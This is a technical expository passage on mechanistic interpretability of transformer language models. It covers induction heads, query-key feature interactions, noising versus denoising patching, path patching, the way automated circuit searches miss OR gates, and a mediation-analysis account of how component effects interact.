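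Query and key composition change where the later head attends, so they involve both the product and the softmax. Value composition with the attention patterns held fixed is a linear chain, like the one between heads A and B at the start of this section. The first head moves information from one position to another, and the second moves it on. Elhage and colleagues treat the pair as a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. The number of possible virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers, even without counting chains of three. In the two-layer model they studied, however, removing all such chains at once barely changed its predictions.

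The clearest case of key composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Aunt Sally … Aunt", in which the model should predict "Sally". The minimal mechanism needs one head in each of two layers:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes to the stream that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head in the next layer forms a query from the present token, "Aunt".
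3. The induction head's key at "Sally" contains what the first head wrote there. Query and key match, so that position gets a high score.
4. The induction head attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output, raising its logit.

Neither head can do this alone. Without the previous-token head, the key at "Sally" contains no information about "Aunt", so the induction head's query has no match. The induction head then attends to the start of the text and does almost nothing. Without the induction head, the information at "Sally" goes unused. The behavior therefore depends on both heads jointly, unless some other head can replace one of them. A one-layer model can only copy earlier tokens that seem plausible after the present one, while a two-layer model can use the token that followed it last time.

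To test this account, Elhage and colleagues ran the two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. The weights also fitted the account. In all the induction heads, the matrix that compares queries with keys favoured matches between identical tokens, and the matrix that determines the output favoured copying.

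Looking at the first head alone is misleading, because its attention pattern shows only that it attends to the preceding token, not that repeating a name depends on it. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram measuring composition mistakenly suggested that the induction heads relied on a single first-layer head. The corrected version shows that two of them also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

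### What queries and keys match on in a large model

In a model trained on ordinary text, the match can involve more than identical tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer Anthropic, continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Anthropic's earlier method traced how one feature influences another with attention patterns frozen. For this prompt, it showed that "Sally" features raised the "Sally" logit, but not why the model attended to "Sally".

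Their new method exploits the product in the attention score. Sparse autoencoders write the stream at each position as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × a fixed weight for the pair) + remaining terms

The remaining terms come from biases and from whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. All the terms sum exactly to the score. Each pair's weight comes from the head's own matrices, apart from an adjustment for normalization, which is replaced with a linear approximation.

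At the second "Aunt", the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general preference for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had supplied the information for the specific match by moving "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, much as the two-head account predicts. Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" for only a chosen 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

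The number of heads in this intervention is a sign that heads interact. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that, without the freeze, later heads began attending to "Sally" when the chosen heads stopped.

A variant of the prompt shows why a score for each feature would not be enough. In this variant, "Aunt Mary Sue" replaces "Aunt Sally", and the second sentence ends in "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features in the query matched "token after Mary" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query separately matched their counterparts in the key. The crossed combinations, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, contributed little. Separate lists of important query and key features would not show which query features matched which key features.

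The answer to a question about a banana's colour depends even more on the pair of fruit and colour. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads whose attention score rose for banana with yellow and fell for banana with red, and another group that did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers expected the model to compute a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

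These are case studies of single prompts, and they explain attention scores rather than attention patterns. A position may receive more attention because its own score is high or because other positions' scores are low, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the second kind of cause by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same product by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable low-dimensional parts. Attention scores are high when features of the query and the key align within one of these parts.

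### From connection strength to joint damage

If we know the formula by which a later component reads the residual stream, we can estimate an earlier component's influence on it without ablation. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this for every pair of components in a single ordinary run of the model. For a later attention head, they calculate how much the earlier component adds to the score of each source position, then take the standard deviation over positions. They use the standard deviation because adding the same amount to every score would leave the attention pattern unchanged. For a later MLP layer, they take the length of the vector that the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs.

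They call these numbers interaction scores and tested them on five Pythia models, open language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they summed its scores over all later attention heads or all later MLP layers. They then subtracted the component's output from what those layers read, leaving the rest of the stream intact, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. Within a layer, the ranking of components by score agreed closely with their ranking by this drop in performance. The average rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for the MLP layers, based on 56 to 156 removals per model.

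This is good evidence that the formulas capture how much later layers depend on a component, but weaker evidence about interactions as defined here. Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time, so they did not measure D(A,B) for any pair, and the sums don't show whether the score for a particular pair is right. Two components can interact through a strong connection, but two heads can also interact without being connected, by feeding the same neuron. The method also treats the normalization divisor as constant, so by design it leaves out interactions that arise from the divisor.

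In a second test, on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues traced which earlier heads fed each part of the circuit, and whether through the query, key or value branch. Among heads after the first layer, the S-inhibition heads ranked first in the name movers' queries but only tenth in their keys, the same distinction Wang and colleagues had drawn from interventions. The other two connections in the circuit also ranked in the top three on the correct branch.

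When first-layer heads are included, the S-inhibition heads fall to third place, and the previous-token heads fall from third to seventh in the ranking for the induction heads' keys. The first-layer heads still rank high on control prompts in which no name repeats, so they seem to act as a constant background. A component can therefore contribute a lot to a computation without being specific to it, and Chen and colleagues warn that a component that contributes a lot may not be necessary.

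Khemais measured joint damage directly. In the two-component case, the starting point is an exact formula. Let H(s, t) be the model's score after one removes a fraction s of the first component's output and a fraction t of the second's. Then

interaction = − ∫∫ ∂²H/∂s∂t ds dt, with s and t each running from 0 to 1

The mixed derivative is the rate at which removing the first component changes the effect of removing the second. If neither removal alters the effect of the other at any stage, the integral is zero. The formula shows where an interaction comes from but not how large it will be. Khemais derives an upper limit on how sharply one attention head can respond, but does not extend it across several layers, where the limit might become too loose to be useful.

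Khemais first studied five small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task, removing the task-relevant part of several components' outputs in two or more layers. Across 1,440 measurements, the joint damage differed from the sum of the separate layers' damages by a median of 0.59 logits. A simpler prediction, the sum of the components' direct contributions to the output, was off by a median of only 0.30 logits. This prediction leaves out both the interactions between layers and the effect of each layer's removal on later computation, and the two resulting errors often partly cancelled.

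The other test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and five IOI prompt pairs with different names. For each pair of prompts, a search over 364 heads and MLP layers selected the six whose patched values best restored the right answer. Three of the five resulting circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each of those, Khemais set the first such head and the first such MLP layer to zero, separately and together:

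| Names in the prompt | Order of the two components | Size of the interaction, relative to the two single damages |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP layer before head | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | MLP layer before head | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | Head before MLP layer | 0.066 |

The last column shows the size of the interaction divided by the sum of the sizes of the single damages. Estimating the joint damage by adding up the single damages gives an error of about a third of that sum for Alice and Bob, and under 7% for Sarah and Tom.

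Three pairs in one model are too few to show how large such interactions usually are. The choice of the first head and first MLP layer was arbitrary, and the pairs differed from prompt to prompt. Only one head appeared in all five circuits. Zero ablation is another reason for doubt, because Li and Janson found that most of the damage it caused in GPT-2 small came from disturbing the model rather than from losing information.

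The sample is also too small to show what determines an interaction's sign. For Sarah and Tom, both single damages were positive and the interaction was −0.117 logits, which ruled out a simple rule that fit the other two cases. Khemais doubts that any rule based on the single damages will work, because the sign depends on how the first removal changes the second component's input and how the second component responds to that change.

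## What ablation, activation patching and path patching find when components interact

Khemais measured interactions by removing two components separately and then together. Most circuit studies instead patch components one at a time, keep those with a large effect, and call the result a circuit. This procedure can miss a component, depending on how that component combines with others and whether the experiment starts from the clean or the corrupted prompt.

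### Noising and denoising

In noising, a researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the clean prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved value, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the researcher puts a saved value from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

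They compare the two on a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed C, and only C affects the output. A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C computes either A AND B or A OR B. In both cases, the score is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the score before and after each patch.

| Patched component | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
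|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| C | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND and neither input of the OR, and denoising does the reverse. The reason is that each patch changes one input and leaves the other alone. Under noising the other input is still 1, which is enough for an OR but not for an AND. Under denoising it is still 0, which blocks an AND but not an OR. (The gap between a component's two scores is itself an interaction, between that component and everything else that differs between the prompts.)

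Heimersheim and Nanda also give a more realistic example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone fails because "Peace" is still missing from the neuron's input. Restoring the neuron's output works because its clean value already includes the effects of the head and both embeddings.

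In a serial circuit, denoising misses an earlier component only when a later one also needs something else that the corrupted prompt has removed, as the neuron needs "Peace". In a pure relay, where head A passes a bit to head B and B passes it to the output, denoising A restores the behaviour because B recomputes its output from the restored value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is therefore too broad when it states as a general rule that, in serial, AND-like circuits, noising finds every component and denoising finds only the output.

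### Path patching, pass by pass

Patching a component changes its influence on everything downstream, so the result does not show which route carried the effect. Suppose A affects the output and B reads from A. B might carry A's whole effect, or A might act directly while B only amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes the two cases by changing only what one component, the sender, contributes to another, the receiver.

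Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their study of the IOI task. With S-inhibition head 8.6 as the sender and the name movers' queries as the receiver, it takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the model on a version of the prompt with three unrelated names, and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt and save every head's output again.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt with head 8.6 set to its value from pass 1 and every other head frozen at its value from pass 2. Save the queries that the name movers would form, but don't let them affect this run.
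4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more, insert the saved queries, and let everything after them respond normally. Compare the logit difference with that of an unpatched run.

Freezing the other heads in pass 3 blocks every path from the sender to the receiver that goes through another head. MLP layers and normalization still respond, so the "direct" influence includes effects that pass through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

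"Interpretability in the Wild" first tested each head's route to the logits, which identified the name movers and negative name movers. It then worked backwards through the circuit to the previous-token heads. Path patching suits components that depend on each other in series, because it tests one connection at a time and still measures the effect on the final answer.

Path patching is harder to interpret when two senders act in parallel. In the earlier softmax example, two heads both raise a later head's attention to the correct position. When the competing position scores 0, removing either head's contribution by path patching lowers the attention weight by only 0.045, because the other head's contribution remains. Removing both lowers it by 0.50. Patching one sender at a time therefore gives two small effects, with no indication that the joint effect is more than five times their sum.

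Wang and colleagues acknowledge that path patching leaves out interactions between heads of the same group. To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, they therefore patched all four heads' outputs together and let the rest of the model respond. The heads carry two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, −0.99 with the position signal inverted, 1.77 with the name signal inverted, and −3.16 with both inverted. Inverting the signals separately therefore lowered the logit difference by 4.54 and 1.78, which add up to 6.32, while inverting both lowered it by 6.71. The interaction is the remaining 0.39, about 6% of the joint drop, so adding the separate effects works well for these two signals.

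### Testing many paths at once

Nothing in the idea of path patching limits it to one sender. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. They unroll the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A hypothesis names the paths that matter. Those paths get the original text, all the others get a different text, and the hypothesis predicts that the output will not change. To score it, they compare the average change with the change that results when no path gets the original text:

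proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change with no important paths)

They applied this to the two-head account of induction, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They measured the absolute difference in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They set the zero point at the hypothesis that the two induction heads do not matter at all. They then restricted what each input of the induction heads could depend on. In the minimal account, values and queries depend only on the token at their own position, read directly from its embedding, and keys depend only on the previous-token head.

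| Restricted input | Minimal account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined account adds routes through other first-layer heads. Several of these heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads evidently also use. This explains the large gains for values and queries. Keys barely improved, which suggested to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that the induction heads also use information from before the preceding token.

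The bottom row bears on interactions. Under the minimal account, the separate restrictions leave 35.9, 51.3 and 46.7 points unexplained, or 133.9 in total, while restricting all three inputs together leaves 71.8. Joint dependence predicts a joint loss smaller than the sum, because a head that already attends to the wrong place loses little more when its values are also wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the measure uses absolute differences, which need not add up even when the underlying effects do.

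Path patching can measure a joint effect if the researcher specifies the whole set of paths in advance, but it does not identify which sets to test.

### An OR that three automated searches missed

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming connection in turn with a corrupted one. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

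The paper also tests ACDC on a tiny transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP layer computes their OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The correct circuit contains both heads, but ACDC finds only whichever one it tests second. When it zeroes the first head, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, the same as before, so it deletes that connection. When it then zeroes the second head, the output drops to 0, so it keeps that connection.

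Conmy and colleagues ran two other methods on the same network. Subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to keep as few components as possible without hurting performance, also found only one of the two heads. The other method ranks heads by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a head changes slightly. It found neither head, because with both at 1 the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, so a small change in either has no effect.

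Conmy and colleagues think the problem is easy to fix in a toy network and argue that explaining real language models should come first. Search order affected their results in one real case, a two-layer model doing induction, but they do not attribute this to an OR gate.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit with only one of the two heads can still do the task, so it passes if that is the only test. Wang and colleagues call this property faithfulness and measure it by how close the circuit's logit difference is to the whole model's. They added a second criterion, completeness, for cases like the OR. A circuit is complete if it and the whole model still behave alike when any set of the circuit's components is removed from both. If a model runs two identical subcircuits in parallel and combines them with an OR, either subcircuit is faithful but not complete, because removing it from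 both leaves an empty circuit that fails and a model that still works.

A less complete circuit can even score better on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a simpler IOI circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their 26-head circuit. The simpler circuit's gaps appeared only when they removed whole groups of heads or random sets of heads.

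Because the number of sets to check doubles with every added component, later work often uses an easier test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call a circuit complete to the extent that removing all of it from the model changes the output. They describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, each with several senders and one receiver. In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions simply add up. They derive two results:

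- Noising recovers all the connections of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates. Denoising recovers all the connections of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.
- The smallest fully faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER connection and one connection from each OR gate. The smallest fully complete circuit has every OR and ADDER connection and one connection from each AND gate.

The second result follows from how many senders it takes to keep a gate active or turn it off. An OR gate stays active if one sender is active, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit keeps one sender and drops the rest. An AND gate turns off if any one sender is removed, so a search for the smallest complete circuit needs to include only one of them. Most existing searches use noising and favor small circuits, so they tend to leave OR gates incomplete.

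### Combining the two procedures

Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. To get a single circuit from ACDC, they add the effects of noising and denoising each connection and compare the sum with the threshold.

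They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search methods: ACDC, a gradient-based method called EAP, and EdgePruning, which learns a mask over connections. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing two connections labelled AND did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one labelled OR did little damage, and removing two labelled ADDER did much more than removing one. This check is useful evidence because it removed pairs of connections, while the labels came from single patches.

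Removing the combined circuit also did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit was more complete. The two were about equally faithful, except with EAP, where the combined circuit was more faithful. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

If a noising search keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate, its result should vary from run to run. To test this, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI, the noising circuits disagreed on this many more connections than the combined circuits did:

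| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The differences are all in the predicted direction, and EAP has the smallest, as one would expect of a method that finds no OR connections under noising. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth down each column to the discovery of more OR gates. Relative to the size of the circuit, however, the excess falls from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC and rises only from 8.4% to 10.2% for EdgePruning. Some of the added stability may also arise because the combined version of EdgePruning averages two masks, and averages vary less.

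The gates fit the known IOI circuit. AND gates mostly join heads with different roles, such as the previous-token and duplicate-token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly join heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. It is unclear how common each gate is, because the counts depend on the search method. ACDC yielded nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of connection, while EAP and EdgePruning yielded far fewer OR connections.

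The labels also depend on the cut-off used in each search. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by giving both circuits the same number of connections, but one search can still keep an ADDER connection near the cut-off while the other drops it. *CLUE* (2025), which applies the gates to removing knowledge from language models, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on post-training, both build on the same classification, so such errors would affect them too.

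Patching compares a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour with a corrupted prompt that does not. If the behaviour depends on an XOR of two inputs, no single pair of such prompts can reveal both inputs. The XOR's output differs between the prompts only if exactly one input changes, so patching the other input has no effect.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation had already met this difficulty. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability inherited it from David Lewis's counterfactual theory, on which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Two kinds of case are a problem for this test. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have been enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one had been thrown, so by this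 test neither rock was a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's rock was plainly the cause, but the bottle would have broken without it.

When both inputs to an OR gate are active, its output is overdetermined. A backup name mover, which takes over only when the name movers are missing, is a case of preemption. Mueller concludes that tests on single components systematically miss causes, and rejects the reply that a few omissions are tolerable. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the tests will miss the more redundant kinds in particular.

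Joseph Halpern's theory of causation repairs the test by allowing changes to several variables at once while holding others at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit. A lender rejects her for being a woman, without checking her credit. Had she been a man, the lender would have run the check and rejected her anyway. We can show that her gender was the cause by changing it while holding fixed the fact that she failed no check. Path patching similarly freezes the other heads. The backup heads stay at their normal, nearly inactive values and cannot take over, so the name movers' direct effect becomes visible.

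When several variables are changed at once, whether one of them counts as a cause can depend on the alternatives allowed for the others. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only if both women act differently, and Halpern's definition counts both as causes. If Julie could also have given nothing, changing her action alone saves Bob, and Jane no longer counts as a cause. Similarly, in ablation, the replacement value for one component can decide whether another appears to matter.

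Mueller also warns that a component can strongly affect a second one that matters to the output and still have little effect on the output itself. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. Mueller found such a case in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for "the next item" with nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, the search found earlier features for single numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

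### How far running both procedures helps

Mueller endorses combining noising and denoising. This works for simple overdetermination, because denoising finds both inputs of an OR, but it does not fully deal with preemption. Suppose head A produces the behaviour on the clean prompt, and head B produces it only when A is inactive. Noising A has no effect because B takes over, but denoising A restores the behaviour, so A is found. B is missed, because noising it has no effect when it is already inactive, and denoising it only copies its value from the clean run, where A kept it inactive.

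Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison fails here because both inputs of their OR gate are active on the clean prompt, but B is not. Mueller recommends, more generally, injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. This could reveal B if the researcher takes B's active value from a run other than the clean one, such as a run with A ablated. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers similarly, by ablating the three name movers and repeating the path patching.

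Nested gates cause a different failure. Suppose the score is 1 if heads P and Q are both active or heads R and S are both active, and 0 otherwise. Noising any one head leaves the score at 1, because the other pair still works. Denoising any one head leaves it at 0, because that head's partner is still corrupted. Both procedures therefore find no effect for any of the four heads, although ablating P and R together reduces the score to 0. Chen and colleagues do not cover this case in their results, because they assume for simplicity that each gate's receiver connects directly to the output.

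A search that deletes connections as it goes does a little better here, but it mislabels some of them. All four heads feed AND gates. If the search tests them in the order P, Q, R, S, noising keeps R and S, and denoising keeps Q and S. The rule for combining these results then labels Q an OR connection, R an AND connection and S an ADDER connection, and leaves P out.

No one knows how often such cases occur in language models. Mueller concedes that simultaneous overdetermination has not yet been shown in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. A search that applies a threshold can still miss small effects. One way to look for missed routes is to delete a finished circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, did this in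 four models and found almost nothing that could replace the original circuit. This is evidence against a compact, fully separate backup, at least one that this search method could find. Deleting the original circuit would also have removed any backup that shares connections with it.

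## The interaction term inside a single-component patching score

Noising and denoising can give a component completely different scores, as they do for the inputs of an AND or an OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the gap between the two scores is exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. They measured this interaction for every attention head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Most circuit studies rank components by noising, so most published rankings include this unreported interaction term.

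### Two scores from four runs

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In a patching experiment, the exposure is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the outcome is the model's score, and the mediator is the component.

Let Y(prompt, component) be the score when the model runs on one prompt and the component has the value it takes on the same prompt or the other one. Y(clean, clean) and Y(corrupted, corrupted) are ordinary runs, Y(clean, corrupted) is the noised run, and Y(corrupted, clean) is the denoised run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define three quantities from these four runs:

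- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- interaction: INT = NIE − PIE

Noising measures the NIE and denoising measures the PIE. INT is the NIE minus the PIE, or how much larger the component's effect is when everything around it comes from the clean prompt than when it comes from the corrupted prompt. INT is +1 for one input of an AND (NIE 1, PIE 0) and −1 for one input of an OR (NIE 0, PIE 1).

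These signs are the reverse of the removal interactions used so far. If M is the component and B is everything that bypasses it, then ablating B means running the corrupted prompt while M keeps its clean value, and

D(M,B) − D(M) − D(B) = [Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)] − [Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)] − [Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)] = −INT

A negative INT therefore has the sign of redundancy, and a positive INT has the sign of joint dependence.

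The names can mislead readers who know the older literature. Pearl (2001) introduced the natural indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. He changes the mediator while keeping the exposure at its starting level, so if the corrupted prompt is the starting level, his quantity is the PIE. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to a follow-up paper, *Slaying the Hydra*, that interpretability researchers' NIE is what epidemiologists call the total indirect effect.

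Pearl had already shown that direct and indirect effects need not add up. In his theorem, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, split what people often take to be the indirect effect into a pure part and a "mediated interactive" part. Applied to patching, this gives

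total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

where PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), the gain from switching everything except the component. For an AND the sum is 0 + 0 + 1, and for an OR it is 1 + 1 − 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the PIE as the component's real effect when they describe INT as inflating or deflating the noising score. This choice is partly a convention. One could equally take the clean run as the reference and say that denoising gets the component's effect wrong by −INT. We can learn from the four runs that the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, but not which state is the right reference.

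### Why every component has a bypass

INT would be zero if everything that differs between the two prompts passed through the component. In a transformer, this never happens for a single attention head or MLP layer, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. For a head, this bypass consists of the stream entering its layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP layer, it is the layer's own input, which also continues unchanged to the next layer. In models that run attention and MLP in parallel, such as Pythia, a head's bypass also includes the output of the MLP in its own layer.

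Patching replaces the component's contribution to the stream but leaves the signal that bypasses the component unchanged. Later layers then receive a sum of one term from one prompt and the remaining terms from another. For example, a name-mover head's output might come from a prompt about Alice and Bob while the rest of the stream comes from a prompt about Mary and John. The effect of this mixture on later heads depends on both parts.

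Patching the whole stream at every position in some layer would leave no bypass, so INT would be zero. But it would also reproduce the other prompt's output exactly, so we couldn't use the result to tell which components matter.

### A limit on the size of the interaction

Let δ_M be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, δ_B the difference in its bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the stream at that point into the score. If z is the stream on the corrupted prompt, then

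INT = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z + δ_B) + Ψ(z)

The four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × K

where K is the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram, that is, the largest size of its second derivative along any direction. The proof needs Ψ to be smooth, which holds for the softmax, for GeLU and for the usual forms of normalization. It integrates the same kind of mixed derivative as Khemais's formula for two ablated components.

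Suppose the stream is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², z = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. Then INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals δ_M × δ_B times the second derivative of Ψ, or 1 × 2 × 2. Halving both displacements reduces INT to 1. If instead Ψ(z) = 2z + 5, which is affine (a linear part plus a constant), then INT = 11 − 7 − 9 + 5 = 0. Under an affine function, moving the component by a given amount always changes the score by the same amount (here, 2 per unit), whatever the bypass is doing, so noising and denoising must agree.

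The bound explains why the choice of corrupted prompt matters so much. If the two prompts are nearly alike, both displacements tend to be short, which limits how large INT can be. But the bound is only an upper limit, and two long displacements produce no interaction if Ψ is flat in the relevant directions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. INT changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, falling for name mover head 9.9 and rising for S-inhibition head 8.6.

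### How differently the two scores rank heads

To see whether INT matters in practice, they ranked all heads by each score and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.989 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. It was 0.509 for IOI in GPT-2 small with a corrupted prompt about three unrelated names, and 0.517 for the "greater-than" task, in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

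Tasks differ in many ways, so a comparison within one task is more informative. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.919. The same reasoning explains why Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias in language models in 2020, found direct and indirect effects to be roughly additive and argued for assuming no interaction. Their corrupted prompts changed only a profession, so they were testing conditions in which interactions are small.

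A correlation of 0.509 overstates the disagreement about heads that matter, though. Under denoising, the heads ranked 19th and 123rd out of 144 have scores of +0.020 and −0.008. More than a hundred heads therefore fall within 0.03 of one another, and their order means very little. The scores of individual circuit heads are better evidence, since with 1,000 prompt pairs most of the differences are far larger than the error of the means:

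| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name-mover | 0.076 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
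| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run adds 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but noising it in a clean run removes only 0.294, about a ninth as much. The difference of 2.281 is the interaction term. For head 9.6, the noising score alone would suggest that the model does the task better without it, although it is one of the three name movers.

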